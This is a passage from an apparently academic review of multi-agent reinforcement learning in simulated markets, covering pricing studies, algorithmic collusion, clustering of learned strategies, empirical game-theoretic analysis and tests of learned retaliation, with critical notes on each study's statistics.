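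Central information doesn't always help. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a test platform for games that mix cooperation and competition, compares 16 training algorithms and finds that the better family of algorithms depends on the game. It suggests that centralised training can destabilise the reciprocity that independent learners discover gradually. If so, a researcher who switches to centralised training to get smoother learning curves may also change which strategies emerge.

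A retail simulation shows how easily such comparisons mislead. Amma (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, trained three sellers for 400 episodes of 24 monthly decisions, with ten seeds per method. Average profit was 0.91 with MAPPO, 0.79 with MADDPG and 0.62 with independent learning. A fourth method, a centralised soft actor-critic, failed to find a profitable policy. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.72 for MAPPO and 1.12 for independent learning, so the difference of 0.29 between their averages has a standard error of about 0.42 and could easily be chance. Amma nevertheless recommends MAPPO as practical and reliable for real retailers. Amma also defines the overall objective as the sellers' average profit, which is what a cartel would maximise. Even a reliable advantage on that measure wouldn't show that a single retailer gains by adopting MAPPO against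 independent rivals.

### A comparison in a simulated supply chain

Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, compared MADDPG with two other learning methods and with fixed pricing rules. MADQN is an independent DQN for each firm. QMIX combines the estimates of separate networks into one joint value and trains them together. Four firms sold the same five products and changed prices weekly for 104 weeks, which made up one episode. A model fitted to the sales of a British online gift retailer from 2009 to 2011 supplied the demand. Each configuration had eight runs of 30 episodes. These are the results when all four firms used the same method:

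| | Mean revenue per firm | Average weekly price change | Fairness of revenue split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | £22,817 | 1.1% | 0.99 |
| **MADDPG** | £89,861 | 1.5% | 0.88 |
| **QMIX** | £393,121 | 2.4% | 0.70 |
| **MADQN** | £997,669 | 3.6% | 0.58 |

The fairness index is 1 when all firms earn the same and 0.25 when one of four earns everything. Hazenberg and colleagues conclude that learning brings in far more revenue than fixed rules but reduces stability and fairness.

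The revenue figures are weak evidence of competitive skill, because the simulated customers hardly reacted to prices. The demand model has an elasticity of −0.072, so a 10% price rise reduces sales by only 0.7% and increases revenue by about 9%. A firm could do very well by raising its prices every week. Hazenberg and colleagues acknowledge that several learning agents exploited this.

MADQN and QMIX may also have learned little. Both started with fully random choices and multiplied ε by 0.995 after each episode. On that schedule, about 86% of their choices were still random in the final episode. The revenue figures also average over all 30 episodes, so they include the earliest, most random ones.

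The significance test compared four firms with four firms and gave p = 0.125, which Hazenberg and colleagues attributed to the small sample. With four pairs, a two-sided test of this kind cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however large the difference, so it could not have produced a significant result. If the test had used the eight runs as its units, the p-value could have been as low as 0.008.

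The study's "Nash equilibrium proximity" can be misleading because it is high when prices have changed little in recent periods. Prices that never move score a perfect 1, even if every firm could gain by changing its own.

### Recognising bad training

The most obvious sign of a training problem is that the firms' strategies are still changing. Frick notes that this can happen even while prices look stable, so steady prices aren't enough to rule it out. Calvano and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires strategies to stop changing in every situation, including those the firms no longer reach. Deep learning methods can't easily pass such a test. Some keep experimenting by design, and Deng and colleagues warn that a DQN can suddenly lose a policy that seemed stable. Deng and colleagues therefore ran each method for a fixed period that had looked long enough in practice. With a fixed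 period, readers should look for evidence that a much longer run gives the same result.

The rule for ending a run can also bias a study's findings. Frick explains that reinforcement-learning studies often declare success once the reward stays above some threshold. In a pricing study, that rule would come close to requiring high prices. Discarding runs that fail to settle has a similar effect if those runs tend to have lower prices. Frick focuses the analysis of strategies on the 36% of cases in which a forced price cut was unprofitable, and warns that this overstates how reliably the method learns to collude.

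Even a neutral limit on training time may affect the results. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped every run after two million periods and found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 allowed prices to 0.24 with 100. A price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37. Calvano and colleagues used the same market but waited for strategies to stop changing, and their profit index was still 0.70 with 100 prices. The gap must therefore come from the training. The stopping rule may explain it, but the replication also restarted the market every 10,000 periods.

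With too few seeds, chance variation can look like an effect. Running one seed for a million periods doesn't solve this, because all the periods share one history. With the replication's standard deviation of 0.184 and 20 runs per condition, the difference between two average indices has a standard error of about 0.058, so a true difference of 0.05 would usually go undetected. Detecting it 80% of the time takes a little over 200 runs per condition.

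An average can also hide differences in how runs ended. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, both firms settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37%. Prices alternated between two states in 24% and followed longer cycles in the remaining 12%. The profit index was similar across most of these groups, so its average is a fair summary. But averaging the strategies across sessions gives an almost flat rule that sets fairly competitive prices in every situation, even though the firms almost always ended up charging more than the Nash price.

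## Finding the strategies that recur

The log of a finished run records every firm's price, output, sales and profit in every period, but not its strategy. To identify strategies, a researcher has to choose a few measures of how firms compete, look for firms or runs with similar values, and name each group. The choices made at each step can lead the researcher to miss a strategy or report one that no firm used.

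### Choosing the measures

A natural starting point is to compare firms by their price relative to the market average and the amount they sell. A firm with high prices and low sales competes differently from one with low prices and high sales, even if both earn the same profit.

Averages still don't show how a firm reacts to its rival. In the logit market, a firm that always charges 1.70 can have the same average price as one that charges 1.70 only while its rival does. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models in cooperation games, therefore plots strategies partly by whether they cooperate after an opponent cooperates and after an opponent defects. The equivalent for a pricing firm would be its average price change just after a rival cuts its price.

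Some measures mostly reflect size or the length of a run. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), which simulates a financial market, groups investors separately within each order of magnitude of wealth so that the groups don't simply divide the rich from the poor. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) grouped 154 AI agents by how they competed for a shared resource, and one of its measures was the longest time an agent went without it. The experiments differed in length, and an agent can't go 100 rounds without the resource in an experiment shorter than that. The paper recommends using experiments of equal length or adjusting for the number of rounds.

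It helps to plot the measures before grouping anything. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026) plots learning traders by order size and the price margin they ask for, across five simulation runs. Impatient traders tended to accept poor prices to trade immediately, while patient ones held out for better prices. Patience was not one of the plotted measures, so its link to a trader's position on the plot suggests that the position is meaningful. But traders appeared in all four quadrants, so these roles may be two ends of a continuum rather than separate groups.

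### Grouping a thousand markets

*Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (Siegieda, 2026) gives a good worked example of grouping. Two Q-learning firms with no production costs sell the same product and take turns setting a price, choosing from seven values between 0 and 1. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and the firms split it if their prices are equal. Each firm sees only its rival's last price. Siegieda ran this market with 1,000 seeds for 500,000 periods each and described each run by its last 50,000 periods.

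The two measures were the average of the lower price and the average of the higher price. Using the average prices of firm 1 and firm 2 would have split some patterns into two mirror images, because the numbering of identical firms is arbitrary. When the firms had different memories, the numbering mattered, so Siegieda used each firm's own average.

Siegieda grouped the runs using k-means, in which the researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres at random, assigns each run to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its runs, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result can depend on where the centres start, so Siegieda used 50 random starts. Before grouping the runs, Siegieda rescaled both measures to have the same spread so that neither would dominate the distances.

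K-means returns k groups even if the runs are scattered evenly, so a researcher needs some evidence that the groups are real. One check plots the total squared distance within groups against k and looks for the point where adding another group stops helping much. The silhouette score compares a run's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

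A run with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 scores 0.75. A score near 0 means the run lies between two groups. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports an average score of 0.458 for three groups, which it calls moderate. A different algorithm, which builds groups by repeatedly merging similar ones, gave a similar division, so the result is not a quirk of k-means. However, both algorithms used the same measures, so any fault in those measures would affect both results.

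Siegieda's checks pointed to four or five groups, and the final choice of four also depended on which grouping made the most economic sense:

| Pattern | Runs | Average lower price | Average higher price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 1/3** | 420 | 0.330 | 0.331 | 0.110 |
| **Prices cycle** | 295 | 0.302 | 0.627 | 0.094 |
| **Both charge 1/2 (monopoly)** | 252 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.125 |
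| **Both charge 2/3** | 33 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.111 |

The average profit over all runs was 0.109, almost exactly what firms earn when both charge 1/3, but in 58% of the runs the firms did something else. Grouping the runs by profit would also have worked poorly, because firms earn the same at 1/3 as at 2/3, although customers pay twice as much at 2/3. Grouping them by average price would have put the cycling markets, at about 0.46, close to the monopoly ones.

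Three of the four groups fall exactly on prices the firms were allowed to charge, so the number of groups depends partly on the list of allowed prices. Siegieda notes that a finer list produced more cycling in earlier work.

We can also use the size of each group to check a paper's conclusions. Siegieda concludes that prices rose when the firms had unequal memories. That is true when one firm remembered an extra period, since the share of runs at the monopoly price rose from 25% to 51%. But when one firm had no memory, 74% of runs settled at a price of 1/6, and the average price implied by the group table fell to about 0.23, from 0.42 when both firms had one period of memory.

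Finding rare groups takes many seeds. The 2/3 pattern appeared in 3.3% of runs, so a study with 20 seeds would miss it about half the time, and a study would need about 90 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. To test whether groups recur, a researcher can split the seeds in half, group the runs in each half separately, and compare the groups' centres and sizes. A run with twenty learning firms still provides only one independent observation, of a combination of strategies, because the firms adapted to one another during training.

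### An economy with a hundred competing firms

In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) looked for strategies in a much larger market. They started with an existing agent-based model of a whole economy, with 1,000 workers, 100 firms that make consumer goods, 20 that make machinery, and a bank. They replaced between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms with Q-learners, while the others followed a fixed rule.

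Each household decides how much money to spend and then visits z_c randomly chosen consumer-goods firms, where z_c ranges from 2 to 10 across the experiments. It buys from the cheapest of these firms first and, if that firm runs out of goods, spends what is left at the next cheapest. Firms can't store what they don't sell.

Under the fixed rule, a firm that has sold out at a price below the market average raises its price by a small random percentage. A firm with unsold goods and a price at or above the average lowers its price. In all other cases, the firm keeps its price and adjusts its output. The rule does not calculate which choice would earn the most.

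A learning firm observes nearly the same two things:

- log(own price / average price)
- log(own output / demand for its goods)

The firm rounds each number to the nearest of a fixed set of values, and the rounded values give the rows of its table. Each action is a percentage change to its price and another to its target output. The reward is the firm's inflation-adjusted profit, or −100 in any period when its assets have run out.

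Training took 100 episodes of 5,000 periods each. In each episode, the economy first ran for 300 periods with only fixed-rule firms, and then the learners took over some of those firms. The share of random choices started at 100% and fell by a tenth of its current value with each episode until it reached 1% at episode 45. Brusatin and colleagues then measured the results over 20 test episodes in which the learners followed what they had learned.

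### Three strategies and where they come from

With a single learner, the strategy depended on how many firms each customer visited (z_c). When z_c was 2, the learner made very few goods and charged extremely high prices, which Brusatin and colleagues call "market power". When z_c was 5, it priced its goods just below its competitors' and far outsold them, which the paper calls "dumping". The strategy switched abruptly at a z_c of around 3, a value the paper places in both ranges.

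The shopping rules explain much of this. The workers make 1,000 × z_c visits per period, spread over 100 firms, so about 10 × z_c workers visit each firm. If a firm is the cheapest in the market, it is the first choice of all of them. A typical firm is the first choice of about 10, whatever z_c is. The most expensive firm sells only to customers who still have money after every other firm on their list has run out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each cheaper firm has a 30% chance of having run out. The number of workers a firm can then expect to serve is roughly:

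| Firms each customer visits (z_c) | Cheapest firm | Typical firm (first choices only) | Most expensive firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| **3** | 30 | 10 | 2.7 |
| **5** | 50 | 10 | 0.4 |
| **10** | 100 | 10 | almost none |

When customers compare more firms, undercutting therefore becomes more rewarding, and the high-price strategy quickly loses the customers it depends on, who are those that visit few firms. That strategy also needs shortages, because nobody would buy from the most expensive firm if the cheaper ones never ran out.

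The budget rule helps explain why the high prices were so extreme. A customer who reaches the most expensive firm has a fixed sum left and spends it there at almost any price. If the firm doubles its price, it takes in the same money but makes only half as many goods, as in Deshpande and Jacobson's quantity-setting market.

An undercutting learner risks little retaliation because the fixed-rule firms respond to the average price, which one firm in a hundred barely moves. It also has no reason to cut its price deeply, since customers rank firms by price and even a slightly lower price puts it first.

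The remaining strategy appeared at z_c = 5 when three or more learners shared one table. The learners produced moderate amounts and charged about the market price. Brusatin and colleagues call this "perfect competition", though they admit that they are stretching the term. They argue that competition between several profit-maximising firms forces the firms into this strategy.

That explanation fits the numbers poorly. With three learners among 100 firms, a customer who visits one of them has only about an 8% chance of having another on the same list, compared with 4% when there are two learners. Three learners with separate tables also kept undercutting, and earned far more than the three that shared a table. The market evidently had room for three undercutting firms, so the shared table probably caused much of the change. An experiment could test this by giving all three firms the table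 that a single learner had developed and checking whether their profits rise.

### How firms with separate policies divide the market

When each learner had its own table, all of them undercut the market as long as there were no more than three. With four learners, some moved to market-level pricing while others kept undercutting. By 15, a few charged high prices and produced little, while the rest were split between the other two strategies. Together, the learners always earned more than the same number of firms with a shared policy.

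This kind of division makes sense in a crowded market. With 20 learners, a customer who visits one of them has a 58% chance of having another on the same list, so firms that all undercut would often take customers from each other. Firms that charge more avoid that competition. A shared table makes such a division difficult, because two firms that observe the same relative price and stock must act the same way.

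Brusatin and colleagues' results don't establish the subtle tacit coordination they attribute to the three undercutting firms. The learners see only an average price and their own stock, so they can't tell which rival did what. Each may have found a profitable position given where the others already were. Whether any of them could gain by moving to another group is a separate question about the stability of the combination.

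The evidence for the groups is also weaker than in Siegieda's study. Brusatin and colleagues identified them by eye from plots of price and sales, without a grouping algorithm or a score for how well the groups separate. They report no repeated training runs, and their error bars show how results vary between 20 tests of firms already trained, which is little evidence of whether a new set of firms would divide the same way. With other seeds, the split might begin at three learners or at six.

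### Effects on output and stability

Brusatin and colleagues also measured the effect on the whole economy. Average output over the last 1,000 periods was higher with any number of learners than with none, and highest with 7 to 15 learners that shared a policy and priced at the market level.

Stability depended more on the strategy. One or two undercutting learners made output more volatile than in the original economy. The paper attributes this to fixed-rule firms losing customers and going bankrupt. With three or more learners sharing a policy, volatility fell below its original level. Learners with separate policies kept undercutting for longer, and volatility fell more gradually as their number grew.

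The paper also tests a sudden 30% increase in households' propensity to spend. Economies with seven learners met the extra demand faster and with less inflation than the original economy, especially when the learners shared a policy.

The comparison is with one simple pricing rule, under which firms sometimes go bankrupt and take a long time to recover. Some of the gain may come from replacing a bad rule, and a better rule written by hand might do as well, so the result does not by itself show that more rational firms are good for an economy.

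A follow-up, *Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning* (Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues, 2026), again finds three strategies under a shared policy and a division into groups under separate ones. But it complicates the claim about output, reporting that as the share of learners increases, output and volatility each rise at some points and fall at others. Output could still be above its original level throughout. The paper also adds a simplified theoretical model in which the best pricing strategy depends on how intensely learners and fixed-rule firms compete. This gives the link between competition and strategy some support from outside the simulation, though the two papers share three authors.

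### What the names imply

The follow-up renames "dumping" to "predatory pricing" and "perfect competition" to "quasi-perfect competition". "Quasi-perfect competition" is more accurate than the original term, but "predatory pricing" makes a stronger claim than the 2024 results support. A predatory firm accepts losses to drive out its rivals, whereas the undercutting learner in the 2024 study earned high profits throughout and priced just below its competitors. Bankrupt firms also returned to the market after a time. "Undercutting" describes this behaviour without implying a purpose.

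The term "predation" fits better in *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), which uses deep reinforcement learning to compute and verify equilibria in a classic model of multi-period competition and finds predatory pricing when firms' costs differ. In a simulation like that of Brusatin and colleagues, a researcher could test the label by checking whether the firm sells below cost, whether rivals leave as a result, and whether the firm then raises its price.

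Brusatin and colleagues call the learners "fully rational" because they explicitly maximise profit, but each learner has only a table with two rounded inputs, neither of which is the firm's own assets. A learner therefore can't become more cautious as bankruptcy approaches, even though bankruptcy costs it 100 per period. It also can't single out a rival for punishment, so a lack of cartels in this economy would be weak evidence about whether better-informed firms would form them.

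The biggest limitation is that 80 to 99 of the competing firms never learn. A learner can undercut them for 5,000 periods without any of them changing its rule, whereas a real shop would probably notice. The strategies are best understood as ways of exploiting that rule in that market. A lone learner stops charging extreme prices when customers compare more firms, and this result seems the most likely to hold elsewhere because it follows from how customers shop.

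### Strategies chosen from a list

*Multi-Strategy Market Dynamics Analysis* (2026), from Beihang University, extends the work of Brusatin and colleagues to 200 firms in four types of market over 1,500 periods. All the firms are trained with PPO. In each period a firm picks a price, a quantity and one of three strategy labels (competition, dumping or market power). These strategies did not emerge from training, which determines how often firms pick each label but can't reveal a strategy that isn't on the list.

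Firms chose competition in 60.8% of the records, dumping in 22.6% and market power in 16.6%. Dumping firms switched to competition with a probability of 0.387, while competing firms switched to dumping with a probability of 0.093. The paper interprets this as evidence that competition attracts firms because it is more profitable.

The researchers largely built that result into the costs. Competitive firms have the lowest variable costs, and dumping firms have costs so high that they make losses "by construction". The reward also includes a small penalty for pricing far from the market average. Learners that move towards competition have therefore found the option that the researchers made cheapest. The reported profits are also inconsistent, since the abstract lists dumping's 4.49 per period as a profit and the results section calls it a loss.

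The study then estimates that shifting the dominant strategy from market power to competition would raise GDP by 28.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.1% to 34.2%. Its doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of how likely each mix of strategies was, and is valid if either model is right. The interval reflects only random variation in the simulated history, so the paper presents the effect as one within its simulation.

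Even there, estimation is an indirect way to answer the question, since a researcher who controls the simulator can make the firms switch and run the economy again. Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, does this for a subsidy in a market where Q-learning firms choose quantities. Each market runs four times from the same starting point with the same random draws: with no subsidy, with some firms subsidised, with all firms subsidised, and with a single firm's subsidy status changed.

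In markets with four firms, a subsidy raised a firm's profit by 125 if its rivals' subsidies stayed the same. Subsidising every firm raised the average profit by only 46, because they all produced more and the price fell. Standard statistical methods that compared subsidised and unsubsidised firms in the same market gave about 151. This was too high because the subsidised firms' extra output had lowered the other firms' profits by about 50 each, which widened the gap between the two groups. Some of the methods could estimate the effect of subsidising everyone to within 10%, but only when they accounted for rivals' subsidies, the share of subsidised firms varied between markets, and the subsidies were assigned at random.

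Demiroglu's figures show why the Beihang estimate needs checking against a direct rerun, which the Beihang study doesn't report. They don't show how far off the estimate might be, because it relies on changes in the whole economy's mix of strategies. A direct rerun would also work for a strategy that emerged from training. A researcher could give the strategy to one firm, then to half of them and then to all, and see how much of the first firm's advantage is left.

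## Working out which combinations of strategies are stable

In Brusatin and colleagues' simulations, firms with separate tables split into strategic groups, which left open whether a firm in one group could earn more by moving to another. A researcher can find out by making the firm switch and measuring its profit. Empirical game-theoretic analysis does this systematically by treating whole strategies as the moves of a small game, estimating the payoffs by simulation, and looking for combinations in which no firm would gain by switching strategies.

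*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the earliest published example to William Walsh's 2001 dissertation on bidding in supply chains. Walsh later joined the IBM group that had simulated price wars between software sellers, and their 2002 paper was the first to argue explicitly for analysing simulated markets in this way.

### Filling in the payoff table

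The researcher picks a few candidate strategies, simulates every combination of them many times, and records what each strategy earns on average in each combination. A candidate can be a handwritten rule or a frozen policy, which is a learned policy with learning and exploration switched off.

Take three identical firms, each of which either undercuts the market (U) or matches it (M). Only the number of undercutters matters, so there are four combinations to simulate:

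| Undercutters | Each U earns | Each M earns | Profitable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 10 | M to U (10 becomes 14) |
| **1** | 14 | 7 | None |
| **2** | 6 | 5 | U to M (6 becomes 7) |
| **3** | 3 | – | U to M (3 becomes 5) |

When a firm switches strategy, the market moves to a different row. In the row with one undercutter, that firm's profit would fall from 14 to 10 if it switched to matching, and a matcher's profit would fall from 7 to 6 if it switched to undercutting. In every other row, at least one firm would gain by switching, so the only stable combination is one undercutter and two matchers.

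Identical firms therefore take different roles, and one of them earns twice as much as the others. A researcher who sees this pattern in a simulation doesn't need to look for a hidden difference between the firms. You can't tell from the table which firm will be the undercutter, since any of the three could be.

There is also an equilibrium in which all three firms choose at random with the same probabilities. If each rival undercuts with probability p, a firm faces no undercutters with probability (1 − p)², one with probability 2p(1 − p), and two with probability p². Undercutting earns 4 more than matching against no undercutters, 1 less against one, and 2 less against two. Its expected advantage is

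4(1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) − 2p² = 4 − 10p + 4p²

which is zero when p = 1/2. Each firm then earns 7.25 on average, compared with 9.33 when exactly one firm undercuts, because half the time two or three firms undercut at once.

*Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) proves that when identical players choose between two strategies, there is always a stable combination in which no player randomises. With more than two strategies, there may not be one, but there is always a stable combination in which all players choose the same strategy or randomise in the same way.

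With n identical firms and s strategies, the number of possible combinations is the binomial coefficient C(n + s − 1, n). For the 20 learners and three strategies of Brusatin and colleagues, this is 231. If the firms all differed, there would be about 3.5 billion. Checking whether one combination is stable requires evaluating only that combination and those a single firm could reach by switching strategy, which is at most seven combinations for 20 identical firms and three strategies.

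### How many runs the table needs

Simulated profits vary with the random draws. If a firm's profit has a standard deviation of 4 per run, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of 4√(2/n). The smallest margin in the three-firm table is 1, between 7 for matching and 6 for undercutting. With 128 runs per combination, the standard error is 0.5, so a true margin of 1 is two standard errors from zero. Even then, the measured margin would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. About 260 runs per combination would reduce that risk to 20%.

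With only ten runs per combination, about 29% of studies would estimate the 6 to be higher than the 7. Most of those studies would wrongly report that two undercutters form a stable combination, which Wellman and colleagues call a spurious equilibrium.

It is often more informative to report a combination's regret, the most that any firm could gain by switching alone. A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the regret by redrawing the recorded runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating it each time. Wellman and colleagues demonstrate this on a small auction game with 20 runs per combination. A general error bound allowed payoff errors of about 5.6, too loose to be useful. The redrawn samples gave an average regret of 0.24 and a 95% limit of 0.72, and the true regret was 0.01.

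Neither calculation covers chance in training. If U is a learned policy, training with another seed may produce a different U, with different payoffs.

### The rush to buy components

The best-known application comes from the Trading Agent Competition, an annual research tournament for trading programs. In its supply-chain game, first held in 2003, six programs each ran a PC maker for 220 simulated days. They bought processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers and sold 16 models of PC.

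In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues describe how the suppliers' pricing rule set off a damaging rush to buy components on the first day. Suppliers charged less when they had more spare capacity, so components cost half their list price that day and were never cheaper afterwards. Each firm had good reason to order most of a year's supply at once, but doing so meant paying for components before knowing how many PCs customers would want. If demand was low, all the firms had to cut their PC prices to use up their stock. One program, TacTex, asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component in its first qualifying game, and others soon copied it.

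The University of Michigan's program, Deep Maize, did best in steady conditions, which the rush prevented. Before the second semi-final, its developers programmed it to ask each supplier on the opening day for 85,000 units of each component, or 170 days of the supplier's capacity. No supplier could deliver that much in time, but each reserved capacity for its offer, which left little for later requests that day. Deep Maize then accepted only what could arrive within 30 days, at most 14,000 units. During one game, someone asked in the tournament chatroom why they couldn't get hard disks.

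Firms in Deep Maize's semi-final heat earned $7.02 million on average, while those in the other heat lost an average of $17.51 million. Deep Maize came second in the final. But the two heats had different entrants and levels of demand, and across all the semi-final and final games the difference in profits was only marginally significant.

The Michigan team therefore built a payoff table from two versions of Deep Maize that differed only in their opening orders. The aggressive version ordered heavily on the opening day, and the baseline version treated it like any other day. The team ran at least 30 games per combination, with and without a firm that made the pre-emptive request. They also estimated how profit depended on customer demand, to correct for chance differences in demand between games. According to Wellman and colleagues, this correction reduced the simulation needed by up to half.

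| | No pre-emption | One firm pre-empts |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive firms in stable combinations** | 4 | 0, 2 or 4 |
| **Probability of being aggressive in a symmetric mixed equilibrium** | 0.82 | 0.03 or 0.99 |
| **Average profit in that equilibrium** | −$9.59m | $5.92m or $7.01m |

Without pre-emption, each additional aggressive firm reduced the six firms' total profit by $20.9 million, yet the only stable combination in which no firm randomised its strategy had four aggressive firms. With pre-emption, it hardly mattered which version a firm used. When firms could also choose whether to pre-empt, every stable combination the team found without randomising had between one and three pre-emptors. So pre-empting was in a firm's own interest, even though it also helped its rivals.

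This is good evidence that blocking early orders raises profits for the whole field in this game. But the result depends heavily on a pricing rule that the organisers came to see as a design flaw, and every strategy in the table was a variant of one program. The result also doesn't show what learning would discover, because most of the competing programs were hand-written. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues designed Deep Maize around feedback control and an idealised equilibrium analysis, as they explain in *Distributed Feedback Control for Decision Making on Supply Chains*. They also came up with the pre-emptive order themselves.

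In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) applied the method to six programs that had competed in 2005 and 2006, after the organisers had changed the suppliers' behaviour and largely ended the rush. Six programs can fill the game's six places in 462 combinations. The researchers reduced these to 56 by having firms in pairs use the same program, but still ran more than 12,000 games at seven processor-hours each.

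No combination of the 2005 programs was stable without randomising. In the mixed equilibrium the researchers found, PhantAgent, which had been eliminated in the semi-finals, had a probability of 0.40, while TacTex, the tournament winner, had 0.11. Tournament success had depended partly on which rivals were present. The shortcut may also have affected the ranking, because the pairing ensured that every program faced at least one copy of itself, and the programs did badly against their own copies, possibly because some always bought on the same days. The researchers also used fixed versions of the programs, so TacTex could no longer learn from one game to the next.

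### Choosing among learned pricing strategies

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) use payoff tables to examine whether firms would choose collusive software. Each strategy in a table combines a trained pricing policy with a rule for adapting it to a new rival. They sort the policies by how well each cooperates with its training partner and how well it does against a rival playing the best response to it. They test Q-learning, language models and upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, which favour promising options they have tried less often. When the firms have equal costs, each kind of algorithm has at least one equilibrium with collusive prices.

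When the firms had unequal costs, the Q-learners colluded much less if their strategies were chosen rationally. Calvano and colleagues had found only a small drop in collusion, but they gave both firms the same learning settings. A payoff table can show whether one firm would do better with different settings, which a simulation of identical learners can't.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats each firm's choice of algorithm settings as its strategy. It finds a unique symmetric equilibrium in which both firms' Q-learning programs use a learning rate of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.22, and make 27.8% of their choices at random. The firms in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment placed far more weight on future profits and eventually almost stopped choosing at random. Firms that choose their own settings may therefore not choose the ones that produced the best-known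 collusive results.

### Strategies missing from the table

A combination can be tested for stability only against the strategies in the table, which are ones that someone thought of or trained. Suppose the three firms could also use a strategy R, which matches the market but cuts its price sharply after a rival undercuts. Three Rs would earn 10 each, like three Ms. If a lone undercutter facing two Rs earned 6 instead of 14, nobody would gain by undercutting, and high prices would be stable, which a table with only U and M would not show.

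Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) add strategies automatically. In this method, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, each firm starts with a single policy, such as choosing at random. The computer then repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the combinations of current policies and fill in the payoff table.
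2. Use the table to calculate a mixture of policies for each firm, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. For each firm, freeze its rivals, draw their policies from their mixtures, and train a new policy that earns as much as possible against them.
4. Add the new policies to the table and start again.

Freezing the rivals solves the non-stationarity problem during training, because each learner faces an environment that doesn't change. Training against a mixture also keeps a policy from overfitting to one partner. In a simple laser-tag game, Lanctot and colleagues found that independent learners earned 34.2% less with partners from other training runs than with their own. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drop was 5.5%.

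Adding strategies doesn't always bring the result closer to a true equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies in which regret, measured against all four, starts at 3, rises to 4 and then 5 as strategies are added, and falls to 0 when the last one is included. Responding only to the current equilibrium can also make the search too narrow, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every existing policy a minimum probability in the mixture.

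The theory's guarantees are of limited use for markets. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the theory focuses on two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and that its guarantees don't hold beyond them. The table also grows quickly. With ten policies for each of five different firms, it has 100,000 combinations, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating the games as the part of the method that takes the most computation.

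Still, the method can change the conclusions drawn from a simulated economy. *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024) compares PSRO with independent learning in an economy of households, firms, a central bank and a government. Households trained with PSRO worked more hours at the firms where they were more skilled.

PSRO might never find strategy R, because retaliating against a rival with a frozen policy is profitable only if that policy responds by backing down, and a firm that always undercuts won't back down. The search is also limited to strategies that use what the policies can observe and the actions they can take. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces trained policies with programs written by a language model, which makes new strategies easier to read, but the search still depends on what the model proposes.

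Researchers can test an equilibrium further by training new challengers against it with different algorithms, starting points and information. In simulations of whole companies, they can replace one company at a time. The largest gain any challenger achieves is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from sampling error. Even if every challenger fails, there may be a better strategy that none of them found.

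## Checking whether a pattern is a strategy or a product of training

Prices may stay high because the firms have learned to retaliate against price cuts, or because they stopped experimenting before either discovered that a cut would raise its profit. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to disturb the market and see how the firms react.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues designed the test that later studies copied. They started each trained pair at its usual prices and forced one firm, for a single period, to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both firms then returned to their learned policies. The rival cut its price in the next period, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the firm that made it. In pairs that normally charged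 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut, and the firm forced to cut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation, which makes the high prices collusion by their definition. A firm facing such retaliation would keep its price high even if it understood the market perfectly.

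They also argued that prices were not simply returning to a stable level. After a small price cut, both firms' prices fell below the cut price in the next period, which is hard to explain as a simple return. Across learning settings, harsher reactions went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

Neither argument is conclusive. The overshooting would be stronger evidence if policies changed smoothly from one situation to the next, but neighbouring rows of a Q-learning table can hold quite different prices, so a disturbed pair can pass through almost any prices on its way back. The correlation may arise simply because disturbed firms drop to about the same price every time, so those with higher usual prices fall further.

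### The same reaction to a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs with frozen policies and got almost exactly the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier behaviour.

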